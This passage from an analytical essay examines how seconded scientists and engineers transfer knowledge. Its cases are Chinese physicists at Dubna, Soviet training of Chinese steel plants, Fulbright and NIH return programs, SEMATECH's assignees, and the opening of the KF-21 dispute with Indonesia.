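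The case that Dubna mattered is stronger for younger physicists, who had missed the chance to study in the West. Dubna gave them access to an accelerator that China could not have built, and daily contact with leading researchers. They could also make mistakes and learn from them before joining the weapons program. Without Dubna, some would have learned from Wang and Qian at home, with poorer equipment. Dubna probably made good physicists better and perhaps trained them faster, but it is hard to believe that it brought the first nuclear test forward by much.

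China lost little by sending these physicists to Dubna. Its work on the bomb's design was only starting when Wang came home. If he had stayed in Beijing from 1956, he could have trained more people there, but he would have had no bomb design to work on for much of that time.

### China's withdrawal

Liu and colleagues say that political tension hampered the Chinese scientists' work at Dubna after the two governments split. In June 1965 the institute's members met to discuss the research plan for 1966 to 1970 and changes to its organisation. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965, Wilson Center Digital Archive) records that China's representative voted against the resolutions and then announced that China would leave on 1 July.

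China withdrew its staff after nine years. It had tested its bomb eight months earlier, so it had less need of foreign training, but the political quarrel is enough to explain the decision. Liu and colleagues judge that the withdrawal affected both the institute and Chinese science. There is no sign that the Soviet Union expelled the Chinese to stop them from learning.

### The dispute over Dubna today

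Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, critics have accused the institute of helping Russia's arms industry. They worry mostly about what the host country gains, whereas the Chinese case was about what visitors took home. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a particle physicist at France's national research agency, makes the accusation in most detail in *Potemkin village of Russian science* (2024). She found that 78 Russian organisations among the institute's listed partners were under sanctions, and that four of its sixteen member states (Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and North Korea) had suspended their participation. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine had stopped taking part in 2022. Russia was by then paying over 80 percent of the budget.

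North Korea's participation had ended earlier, in 2015. A sanctions database that Hryn'ova reproduces lists three North Koreans who worked in the institute's laboratories, and all three entries end on 30 March of that year. North Korea was a founding member, and its staff kept posts at Dubna for years after its first nuclear test in 2006.

Hryn'ova's second paper (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, describes the town around the institute. The missile design bureau Raduga and a factory that makes its cruise missiles are across the Volga from the laboratories. The heads of these firms and of the institute have sat on a joint board for the town since the early 1990s. The institute also helped found a local university that, according to Hryn'ova, trains staff for arms makers, and the institute has worked on drone engines with a Russian conglomerate.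 She argues that long cooperation with the institute on training, research and infrastructure allowed Russian missiles and bombs to improve rapidly.

Hryn'ova relies mainly on public sources, including the institute's own research plans and a book by a former mayor. They are good evidence of contacts between the institute and the arms makers, some of them close. Her claim about missile improvements is harder to establish, because Raduga had been designing missiles for decades and could have hired engineers from elsewhere. To support it, she would need to show what particular people or projects contributed to a weapon.

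The institute's charter says that its results may serve only peaceful purposes. Its former scientific secretary, B. Starchenko, wrote in 2006 that its technology transfer was meant for industry and medicine, and would help to pay for basic research. These statements of general policy do not answer the specific allegations about arms makers. A rule about results also does little to control how scientists use their skills. JINR's *Recalling founders* (2021) calls Wang one of the creators of China's atomic weapons, and he could take up that work without using any results from Dubna.

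CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and stopped new collaborations with Russian institutions and with the Dubna institute. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse at the end of November 2024, so scientists working for Russian institutes lost their place in its experiments, though Russians employed by institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute, whose research plan for 2026 still includes joint projects with CERN. Ukraine, by contrast, placed the institute under sanctions in August 2025.

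## Measured effects of training and return: steel plants, Fulbright fellows and HIV researchers

Historians can judge how much physicists brought back from Dubna to the Chinese bomb program, but they cannot measure it, because they have no comparable program whose physicists never worked there. Economists have come closer to such a comparison in civilian work by finding groups of factories or scientists that differ mainly in whether they received training or a returnee. They have studied Chinese steel plants with and without Soviet trainers, foreign scientists who had to leave the United States after their doctorates, and African researchers whose colleagues came home from American universities. These studies measure the effects of training and return, though none of the people in them were secondees at a joint laboratory.

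The studies also bear on *absorptive capacity*, a home program's ability to use what a returnee brings. A returnee needs equipment, colleagues who can follow the work, and money to continue it. A program without these may make little use of a good returnee's knowledge. Where they are plentiful, the staff may already know most of what the returnee has learned.

### Soviet machines, with and without Soviet trainers

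In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build heavy industry through a scheme called the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used annual plant reports to follow 304 steel plants in the scheme until 2000. Each plant was meant to duplicate a Soviet one and to receive modern Soviet machinery and about three years of training. Engineers would take classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, supervisors would learn production planning and statistical quality control, and technicians would learn to run the new machines.

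The trainers mostly travelled to the learners, the reverse of secondment, so a whole workforce could learn together on the machines it would keep using. A secondee learns on the host's equipment and then has to teach colleagues at home who may never have seen it. The steel results therefore probably overstate what secondees could achieve in the same time.

Almost all the Soviet equipment and training arrived late. Soviet factories struggled to meet the Chinese orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The Soviet experts first had to learn to operate the newest machines, then wait for their translators to learn Chinese. Meanwhile the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries in July 1960, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

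Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. A training team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before visiting Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American specialist in the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. At Tangshan, which had the same furnace, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan still had equipment like that of a 1930s factory.

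One visitor's impressions of three plants prove little, but Giorcelli and Li found the same pattern in the statistics for all 304. They compared how each plant's output changed after the transfer with how output changed at the other plants over the same years. In simplified form, their equation is:

log of output = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training + error

"Machines" is 1 for plants that received Soviet machinery and 0 for those that did not, and "training" is coded the same way. The plant effect accounts for lasting differences between plants, and the year effect accounts for events that affected all of them. The coefficient β measures how much better plants with machines did than those with nothing, and γ measures what training added to the machines. Giorcelli and Li estimated β and γ separately for each year, from five years before the transfer to forty years after.

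This comparison is fair only if the three groups would otherwise have developed alike. In the year before the transfer was due, the groups had similar output, productivity and staff, and their output had followed similar trends for five years. The Chinese government could not easily have sent the Soviet machines and experts to the most promising plants, because the machines suited particular designs and the translators had learned the vocabulary of particular projects. Giorcelli and Li also found no sign that the government later favoured the trained plants with extra materials or loans.

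Machines alone made no clear difference for two years, probably because nobody at the plants knew how to run them properly. After seven years, the plants that had received only machines were producing 12 percent more steel than plants that had received nothing. The advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

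Training added about 8 percent to steel plants' output within two years, compared with machines alone. The gap grew to about 19 percent after twenty years and 49 percent after forty. Trained plants used about as much labour, coke and iron as plants with only machines, so most of the gain came from using these inputs more efficiently. The pattern was similar in the scheme's other industries, where firms with training had 41.5 percent more value added in 1985 than firms with only machines.

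No plant received training without machines, so Giorcelli and Li cannot show what trained staff would have achieved with the old equipment. This limits what the results imply about secondees, who usually bring home no machinery. The British and French nuclear scientists brought none, and their programs had to wait for factories and materials.

### Why the training lasted

The Soviet experts taught some simple techniques. Their sampling methods cut the time needed to analyze the chemical composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught engineers to maintain furnaces to prevent breakdowns. The trained plants scrapped less steel, and their customers rejected less of it.

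A textbook could have explained much of this, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from tacit knowledge. They measure the combined effect of classes, demonstrations and supervised practice. But the plants that received only machines also had the blueprints, and at Tangshan these were evidently not enough.

The trained plants kept improving after their teachers had left. By the late 1960s, when much of the Soviet machinery was obsolete, they were more likely to replace it with continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into semi-finished shapes, and to adopt a new process that blows oxygen through molten iron. They also opened their own technical schools and research laboratories, which were especially useful during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. They did this without Soviet help and under a Western trade embargo. The training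 had therefore increased their absorptive capacity by preparing them to learn things the Soviet experts had not taught.

The knowledge also spread to neighbouring firms, partly because the trained plants offered courses to engineers from related plants. Suppliers and customers of the trained plants produced about 20 percent more than those of plants that received only machines.

The 49 percent is uncertain. The figures come from a command economy whose managers had an incentive to exaggerate, although the reports were for internal use, other steelmakers checked them, and customers could verify how much steel they had received. Some of the later growth may also have come from reinvestment. Plants could keep a small share of their profits and spend it on better equipment, so one that did well in the 1960s could afford to modernise sooner.

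China was also starting from a low level. In 1957 fewer than 35 percent of technical staff in its factories had studied beyond technical middle school, so a few years of good teaching could make a large difference. An advanced program would probably gain less from it. Giorcelli and Li also discuss research by Stephan Heblich and colleagues, who found that by 2010 the counties with the scheme's projects had lost their advantage over similar counties because they had specialised too much and innovated too little. The trained plants could still have outperformed the untrained ones while their regions fell behind.

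### Fulbright fellows who had to go home

A government can pay to train people abroad and then fail to get them back. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts emigration among the highly skilled at 10 to 50 percent in many poorer and smaller countries. The American government's Fulbright program, which brings foreign graduate students to the United States, tries to prevent this by requiring fellows to spend two years in their home country before they can apply for a US work visa.

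The economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie used this rule to study what happens when scientists have to return. In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science* (2012), they matched 244 fellows who earned American doctorates in science or engineering with 244 foreign students who were free to stay. Each pair had studied in the same field at the same university and finished at about the same time, if possible with the same adviser.

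The rule requiring Fulbright fellows to return home worked for most of them. About 77 percent spent some time in their home countries after their doctorates, compared with 36 percent of the other students. About 12 percent of the fellows seem never to have left the United States, since the rules allowed delays for further training and, rarely, exemptions. A secondee is more likely than a fellow to go back because a job is waiting at home.

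Kahn and MacGarvie's later study of 249 pairs, *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (2013), counted how often scientists in the home country cited each group's work. The fellows received 113 percent more home citations per article, but their total was not significantly higher, and they tended to publish less.

The average combines very different results for poorer and richer countries. In poorer countries, scientists cited a fellow's article more than three times as often as one by a comparable scientist who had been free to stay. In richer countries there was no reliable difference. The percentages are large partly because citations from home were rare. One year's articles by a scientist in the study typically received about 0.05 citations from home in a given later year, compared with 0.74 from the United States.

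Most of the difference seems to come from living in the country. When Kahn and MacGarvie controlled for where the scientists lived, the fellows' advantage shrank and was no longer clearly significant. The advantage also grew with years since the doctorate, as one would expect if local researchers gradually got to know the returnee.

Going home to a poor country reduced fellows' research output. In the Kahn and MacGarvie chapter of 2012, fellows from countries at the 25th percentile of income per person published about half as many articles as comparable scientists who could stay in the United States, and about 82 percent fewer as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. The differences were not significant for fellows from countries at the 75th percentile. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, again found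 a large loss of output in poor countries and none in rich ones. A poor country may therefore get a scientist whose work is well known locally but who rarely has the resources to run a laboratory.

The returnees kept some of their American contacts. Fellows wrote 65 percent more articles with authors in both their home country and the United States, and the increase was mainly among fellows from poorer countries. Yet fellows whose countries had little research in their field cited American work about 19 percent less than comparable scientists did. Across all the fellows, American citations seem to start declining about nine years after the doctorate. A returnee's knowledge of the leading edge of a field goes out of date, and would do so sooner in a faster-changing field.

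### Were the fellows different to begin with?

The main weakness of these studies is that the fellows were not a random sample of foreign students. Reviewing the 2012 chapter in the World Bank's *The impact of studying abroad*, the economist David McKenzie objected that students who want to stay in America may avoid a fellowship that forces them to leave. Those who accept it may care less about a research career, or more about their home country, than students who look similar on paper. He suggested comparing people who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one.

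McKenzie still thinks such rules may have large effects. In his research with John Gibson on Papua New Guinea, many highly skilled people seemed to have returned from Australia because of a two-year requirement, and few of them left again.

Stephan (2012), in *Comment on "The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation"*, notes that selection could bias the comparison in either direction. The best students may turn down a fellowship with conditions, but the selectors choose on merit and may send a strong student to a weaker university than the student could otherwise have entered. She also points out that more than a third of the fellows came from Mexico, but very few of the comparison students did.

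Kahn and MacGarvie tested whether the difference in citations arose because the fellows had always worked on subjects that interested researchers at home, who would have cited them wherever they lived. They controlled for how often the fellows had cited research from home before graduating and, separately, excluded agricultural and environmental scientists, whose work is often local. The difference in citations from poorer countries remained. These checks cannot rule out differences in ambition or talent, so the evidence on citations is stronger than the evidence on lost output. Fellows from rich countries did not publish less, which is evidence against the fellows simply being weaker scientists. But the most ambitious students from poor countries had the strongest reason to avoid going back, which could produce the same pattern.

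Stephan also suggests that professors, who usually pay students from their own grants, may put less effort into training a student whose money comes from elsewhere. That student could leave with fewer skills and contacts. A host laboratory might treat a secondee the same way, particularly if a foreign government pays the salary and the secondee will leave in two years.

### Colleagues of returning HIV researchers

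Citations show that people at home knew about a returnee's work, but not that it improved their own. *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023) looks at returnees' colleagues. It studies a program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, that brought African researchers to American universities for training in HIV and AIDS research. The program used visa restrictions, return agreements and money for restarting their work to encourage them to go home.

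Of the 426 Africans who took long courses between 1988 and 2014, 244 went home and continued to publish. Fry and Ganguli identified 2,519 scientists who already worked at the institutions the returnees joined and had published on HIV or other neglected tropical diseases. They compared the change in these scientists' output after a returnee arrived with the change among similar scientists at African institutions that had received no returnee.

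The colleagues published about 5 percent more, or about 0.04 extra articles per person each year. Each returnee had some fourteen colleagues in the field, so the total came to about 2.7 extra articles per returnee over five years. The extra articles were mainly about HIV and appeared in more widely cited journals. Articles with foreign co-authors rose by nearly 9 percent, but the colleagues did not lead more studies of their own.

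Policy documents also cited the colleagues' research about 5 percent more often. The increase came from documents on HIV and from the World Health Organization, not from African policymakers. The chance that a colleague held an NIH grant in a given year rose by 0.15 percentage points, a large relative increase because only about 0.1 percent held one in an average year.

Institutions that attract returnees might have been improving anyway, so Fry and Ganguli also compared the returnees' colleagues with scientists in other fields at the same institutions. In this comparison, the colleagues' publications rose by about 15 percent. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the comparison group.

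Only about 1 percent of the colleagues wrote an article with the returnee, and leaving out those articles barely changed the results. Fry and Ganguli infer that the returnees helped their colleagues mostly by introducing them to American researchers. American grants rose more than grants from the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, which fits this explanation.

If returnees mainly provide introductions, colleagues who already have good contacts should gain little. *Bridging the Gap* (Fry, 2022) tested this on the same kind of returnee and found that the benefit went to scientists without links to the world's top institutions. Fry and Ganguli describe a similar result from China's Thousand Talents program, which paid scholars abroad to return. The returnees' colleagues wrote more articles with foreign co-authors, but only at lower-ranked institutions. *Migration and Global Network Formation*,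 a study of women scientists in developing countries, starts from the hypothesis that a returnee's success in connecting people also depends on support from the institutions at both ends.

Fry and Ganguli estimate that the program cost about $9,200 for each resulting article. They divided a training cost of $80,000 by 8.7 articles, an average of six by each returnee plus the 2.7 by colleagues. This estimate credits the program with everything the returnees published, although some of them would surely have published something without it.

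### What a home program needs

Weak home programs seem to gain more from each returnee in some ways, but make less use of the returnee's own ability. Scientists in poor countries paid the most attention to the Fulbright fellows' articles, and the least connected African researchers gained the most from a colleague's return. But the fellows in poor countries lost the most output. A government that wants to benefit from its secondees may need to spend as much on their laboratories at home as on their time abroad.

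Returnees may have little effect on other researchers if they join an institution that is too small or where nobody is publishing in the field. Fry and Ganguli could measure effects for only 179 of the 244 returnees because the rest had gone to such institutions. Those returnees may have taught students or treated patients, but they had no established research group to improve.

The experience of the steel plants suggests that a home program can quickly improve its ability to absorb new knowledge if it uses returning staff as teachers. Anshan, one of the largest steelworks, sent skilled workers to new plants in other regions. A program that gets back enough secondees to run courses would probably benefit for longer than one that gets back a single specialist and has them operate a machine.

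A break in relations with the host would also affect the two groups differently. The African colleagues seem to have benefited from continuing contact with American scientists and funders, which an American government could have cut off. The trained steel plants lost all contact with their teachers in 1960, but their advantage kept growing for decades.

Fellows who returned to rich countries did not clearly increase home citations, but this is weak evidence that an advanced rival learns little from its returnees. Researchers in rich countries could read the fellows' articles wherever they had been written. A secondee from a closed laboratory may also bring home unpublished knowledge, which the citation studies could not detect.

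### No rivals to compare

In all three settings, the host wanted the learners to benefit. The Soviet Union was building up an ally's industry, and the United States wanted to contain an epidemic and improve its relations with other countries. The economists measured what happened after people received training, and had no reason to measure whom the hosts refused to train or what the trainers withheld.

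These studies also measured absolute gains. Giorcelli and Li compare Chinese plants with one another, not with Soviet steelworks that might have competed with them. Kahn and MacGarvie come closest to measuring the host's loss, because they checked whether American scientists cited the fellows less. American scientists cited fellows from poorer countries about 36 percent less, but the drop was no longer significant once Kahn and MacGarvie left out regional journals and allowed for finer differences between fields. Even a real drop would be weak evidence about relative gains, because a state does not become less secure when its scientists cite fewer foreign articles.

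The Fulbright sample contains no fellows from China, India, South Korea or Taiwan, the four places that sent the most doctoral students to the United States. Kahn and MacGarvie explain that the number of fellows from each country has always depended partly on American foreign policy, and that Soviet bloc countries sent none while the Soviet Union existed. A comparison of scientists who got into a program cannot show whether rivalry kept a country's scientists out altogether.

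The clearest effect of suspicion on staff comes from the early days of the steel scheme. Before Soviet aid began, Chinese leaders had agreed to employ Japanese engineers who were still in Manchuria after the war, partly to train young Chinese staff. Soviet experts took over from them once they arrived in large numbers. Giorcelli and Li report that China did not let the Japanese operate the newer Soviet machines, for fear that they would spy for Japan or the United States. China could restrict them to older equipment because the Soviet experts could train its staff instead. Most of the Japanese had gone home by 1953.

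## Rival chip makers sending staff to SEMATECH

SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987, is a better case of rivals sharing staff than the steel, Fulbright and HIV studies, in which people went home to places that did not threaten their hosts. SEMATECH's members sold competing products, yet they lent it more than half of its technical staff, usually for two years at a time.

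Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in the world chip market by 1985, largely because they were better at manufacturing. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that Japanese plants processed two to three times as many silicon wafers as American plants with the same equipment. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by setting up SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a joint laboratory with its own chip factory in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department paid roughly half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

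### The assignees

SEMATECH called its seconded staff "assignees". In March 1991, they made up 212 of the 336 managers and technical staff in its operating divisions, according to *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Individual members had sent between 2 and 38. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) gives a similar figure of about 220 out of 400 technical staff, and reports stays of 6 to 30 months.

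According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), more employees applied for posts at the consortium because senior executives took an interest in it. William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, recalled in the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) that member companies had to be convinced to send their best people and to reward them afterwards with a promotion, a bonus or some recognition. Good engineers who returned without any reward tended to leave for competitors, who knew who they were. A company that neglected a returning engineer could therefore lose more to a rival than the engineer would have given away while working at SEMATECH in Austin.

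GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who went home between June 1990 and May 1991. Fourteen called the experience valuable or very valuable, and thirteen thought it was valuable for their careers. Almost all would have gone again. The answers are encouraging, but they come from a small group and don't show what the engineers did with their new knowledge.

GAO spoke to seven company executives on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, and five named personal contact through the assignees as the best way of getting technology home. One preferred workshops and another preferred written reports. Their companies had adopted SEMATECH's methods for testing and improving equipment, its techniques for designing factories, and an ozone system for controlling bacteria in a factory's water supply. The companies still had to fit these into their own plants, and some had to wait until they built a new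 one. The executives helped to oversee SEMATECH, so they may have been inclined to praise it, and their companies could have learned some of what they listed from a written report.

### From manufacturing processes to suppliers

Under the first plan, SEMATECH's members would have learned chip making from one another. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), the government's first annual assessment, describes plans for the Austin factory to produce two kinds of memory chip and then move to progressively finer circuits, 0.35 microns wide by 1993. IBM and AT&T would supply the starting technology. Members' engineers would train on the production lines, and rotating assignees would take the technical and practical knowledge back to their companies.

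But the companies competed on this knowledge, because a manufacturer that gets more working chips from each wafer has lower costs. Much of it was also tacit. Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998) explains that chip making takes more than a hundred steps, and that manufacturers often mastered a step by experiment, without understanding the science behind it, and had trouble repeating it on other machines. Rivals therefore had reason to question an engineer who had made a step work in her own company's plant. Spencer remembered an assignee whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

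Early in 1989 SEMATECH began to concentrate on the American companies that supplied chip makers with equipment and materials. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011) dates the switch to February. SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget inside the consortium, but by 1991 about 48 percent was going to outside research, mostly under contracts with suppliers. In 1992 its expensive factory in Austin was running at only about 60 percent of capacity.

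Ham and colleagues say the main reason was members' reluctance to share process technology critical to their market success. GAO instead points to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. Moore offered two more reasons. Members had joined for different things, some wanting the next generation of chip technology and others joint research on manufacturing. They also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) likewise report in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the original aims proved hard to achieve.

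GAO's account was written closer to the events, but companies that shared in $100 million a year of public money had little reason to tell federal auditors that they were holding back. Ham and colleagues drew on interviews almost a decade later, when the subject was less sensitive, with industry figures including Spencer, who had not been in charge when the change happened. The two explanations are compatible. The suppliers' troubles probably account for the timing and for where the money went, while the members' caution helps explain why most of them were willing to drop the work on processes. Fear of leaks is unlikely to have been the only cause, because the first plan had technical problems that complete openness would not have solved.

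Some of the fear was also misplaced. GAO reports that once the members started talking, many found they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. They could hardly have learned this without letting their staff talk to competitors. Moore thought the discussions saved his industry from following a number of blind alleys.

Working with suppliers made it easier for the chip makers to cooperate, but the suppliers worried that their secrets would reach competing suppliers through the shared facility. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' premises, and it generally let the suppliers own any resulting intellectual property. Selete, a Japanese consortium that began in 1996, had a similar problem. It put up temporary barriers between competing machines in its central laboratory and started testing some equipment at suppliers' sites.

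LSI Logic and Micron Technology withdrew from SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris withdrew in 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that the consortium had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was now giving cash to equipment companies.

### The race to learn

One theory of why cooperation of this kind breaks down comes from the management scholar Gary Hamel, who in 1991 described alliances between competitors as a race to learn. Each partner wants the other's skills, and the first to acquire enough of them needs the alliance less and can demand better terms or leave.

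Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explain the race between partners by distinguishing private benefits, which a company earns by using what it has learned in its own business, from common benefits, which all the partners share. The higher the ratio of private to common benefits, the more fiercely the partners compete. The ratio depends on what they call relative scope, roughly the share of a company's business that the alliance covers. A company with much of its business outside the alliance has more places to use the lessons for its own benefit.

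The race to learn can end a useful project. Suppose companies A and B each pay $1 million a month for a joint laboratory. A needs 12 months to learn what it wants from B, but B needs 24 months to learn what it wants from A. The joint work earns each company $5 million, but only at month 24. Once A has learned what it wants at month 12, staying would cost it another $12 million to earn $5 million, so it leaves, and B has learned only about half of what it wanted.

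If the joint work were worth $20 million to each company, A would make $8 million by staying. But if B could take $10 million of profit from A in the market once it had learned everything, A would be $2 million worse off staying than leaving, so it would abandon a project that more than covers its costs.

B may expect this and tell its staff to share less, so that A takes longer to learn. A can do the same, and then both are paying for a laboratory where they learn slowly. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* argues more generally that being a good partner invites exploitation, and that partners who exploit one another reduce what they can learn together. It classifies companies by how receptive they are to others' knowledge and how open they are with their own. The engineer with the locked file cabinet had orders to be receptive but not open, which the paper calls competition. If every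 member had given its staff the same orders, nobody would have shared anything with her.

Two features of SEMATECH made such a race less attractive. First, all the members could buy better American equipment, which made it mostly a common benefit, so the move to suppliers lowered the ratio that Khanna and colleagues describe. Second, a member had to give two years' notice before leaving. Even if company A in the example had given notice on the first day, it could not have left before month 24, and by then B would have finished learning.

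The departures from SEMATECH do not fit the theory well. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris seem to have left because they expected to learn too little, and nothing in their complaints suggests that they had already learned enough. Most other members stayed and kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, criticises the framework of Khanna and colleagues for relying on simple economic models that are somewhat detached from how companies manage alliances. SEMATECH gives that criticism some support, since its members renegotiated the consortium's purpose when they could not agree to share their processes.

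### Sending weaker staff

A member that distrusts its partners can also keep its best people at home. This was a common complaint about the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American computer and electronics companies founded in 1982. Weaker engineers have less to give away, but they also bring less home, and if every member sends them, the laboratory will produce little worth learning.

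The complaint does not prove that MCC's members were protecting secrets. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes a tension at MCC between long-term research and the members' wish for quicker commercial returns. A company that expected nothing useful for years would hesitate to send a good researcher, even if it trusted the other members. Limited money and staff can have the same effect. According to Irwin and Klenow, executives of smaller chip makers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford SEMATECH's dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

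The government watched for the problem at SEMATECH, and Mayer proposed judging the members' commitment partly by the quality of their assignees. Five of the seven executives whom GAO interviewed rated the assignees' quality as high or very high, and the other two would comment only on their own companies' people, whom they rated highly. Moore said industry had agreed for the first time to put good people into a partnership with the government. The executives and Moore all had a stake in the answer, so a comparison of the assignees' earlier records with those of colleagues who stayed at their companies would be more convincing.

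### Members' research spending

If the members were getting useful results from Austin, they might have stopped paying for the same research at home. Irwin and Klenow tested this with the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders. They estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

research spending ÷ sales = company effect + year effect + age effect + a × last year's ratio + b × membership + error

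The company and year effects work as in the steel study, and b measures how membership changed a company's research spending relative to non-members. In their main estimates, membership reduced spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They applied a typical figure of 1.4 percent to the $20.7 billion that the members in the sample sold in 1991, and concluded that SEMATECH had reduced members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

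Irwin and Klenow favor sharing as the explanation for the fall in members' research spending. Fourteen companies that each test the same new machine do the work fourteen times, while a joint laboratory can do it once. If SEMATECH had instead committed its members to research that also benefited others, and that each would otherwise have left to someone else, their spending should have risen. Irwin and Klenow also cite a press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

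Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious faults in the study. When they reanalyzed the same data, they could not reproduce many of the results, and one published reduction of 1.04 percentage points shrank to 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang added more companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still imprecise and changed with the method and the sample. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' spending somewhat. In a talk published in the same volume, Flamm put the difference between members and non-members at roughly zero.

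They also denied that the direction of the change shows what the consortium was doing. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before developing different products. If they share that work, each pays half as much for it, and a product that was not worth developing before may become worthwhile. Sharing would then increase research spending.

The $300 million figure is therefore too uncertain to measure spillover. Even a firm figure would combine what the assignees brought home with the effects of reports, workshops and better machines. The executives' preference for assignees, which is based on five opinions, remains the best evidence that people mattered more than documents.

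### Companies of one country

SEMATECH's members were rivals, but they were subject to the same law. Congress had relaxed the antitrust rules in 1984 so that competitors could do research together, and American courts could enforce their contracts and patents. There was already a rule about who owned what an assignee invented in Austin, and the consortium's general counsel told Semiconductor Digest that ownership generally followed inventorship. Rival governments have no court with the same power over both of them, and the relative gains they worry about include military ones.

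The members also shared a foreign competitor, and the government paid half the cost. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out. The work they chose was also fairly undemanding. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, SEMATECH concentrated on projects of one to three years with suppliers, so it is a poor example of long-term research among direct competitors.

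SEMATECH was founded to resist Japanese competition, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese applicant with American operations. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang identify it as NEC. But SEMATECH's members could still work with Japanese companies elsewhere. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens, and Texas Instruments was doing the same with Hitachi. An engineer could return from SEMATECH in Austin and join a project with companies that it excluded. Mayer had listed this as a matter for the government to watch.

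When federal funding ended, SEMATECH began to admit companies from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, first to a project on larger wafers and in 1998 to a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH. Assignees filled about 90 percent of the wafer project's technical posts. Some people in Washington objected that foreign companies would benefit from a decade of publicly funded work. According to Ham and colleagues, the resulting restrictions required foreign members to get written permission to use unpublished data that SEMATECH had produced with federal money, and gave them no guaranteed right to license its patents. These rules covered explicit knowledge but could do little about what a Korean or Dutch engineer might learn from an American colleague who had worked in Austin for years.

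No Japanese company joined, and Ham and colleagues think admitting one may have been politically impossible. Japan's ten largest chip makers considered taking part in the American work on larger wafers but set up Selete instead. Samsung, one of the American project's Korean founders, agreed in 1997 to take part in Selete and left the American project at the end of that year.

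## Indonesian engineers on South Korea's KF-21 fighter

In early 2024, South Korea accused visiting Indonesian engineers of trying to take home data about the KF-21, a jointly developed fighter aircraft. The engineers were secondees employed by PT Dirgantara Indonesia (PTDI), the Indonesian state aircraft maker, and lent to Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which was developing the plane. SEMATECH's members could take a dispute over an engineer's knowledge to an American court that had authority over all of them, but in this case the host's own police and prosecutors had to decide what the visitors had been entitled to keep. South Korea and Indonesia are not military rivals, so fear of the partner's air force had little to do with the dispute.

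### The bargain

The two governments signed a letter of intent in 2009 and settled the terms in January 2016. Indonesia would pay about 20 percent of the development cost by June 2026, an amount set at 1.7 trillion won and later reduced to 1.6 trillion (about $1.2 billion). According to Asia Business Daily, KAI would pay another 20 percent and the South Korean government the remaining 60. In return for its share, Indonesia would get one prototype, technical data and the right to build 48 of the jets itself. GBP reports that PTDI would also make the composite wings and the tail surfaces, and fit the weapons the Indonesian air force wanted.

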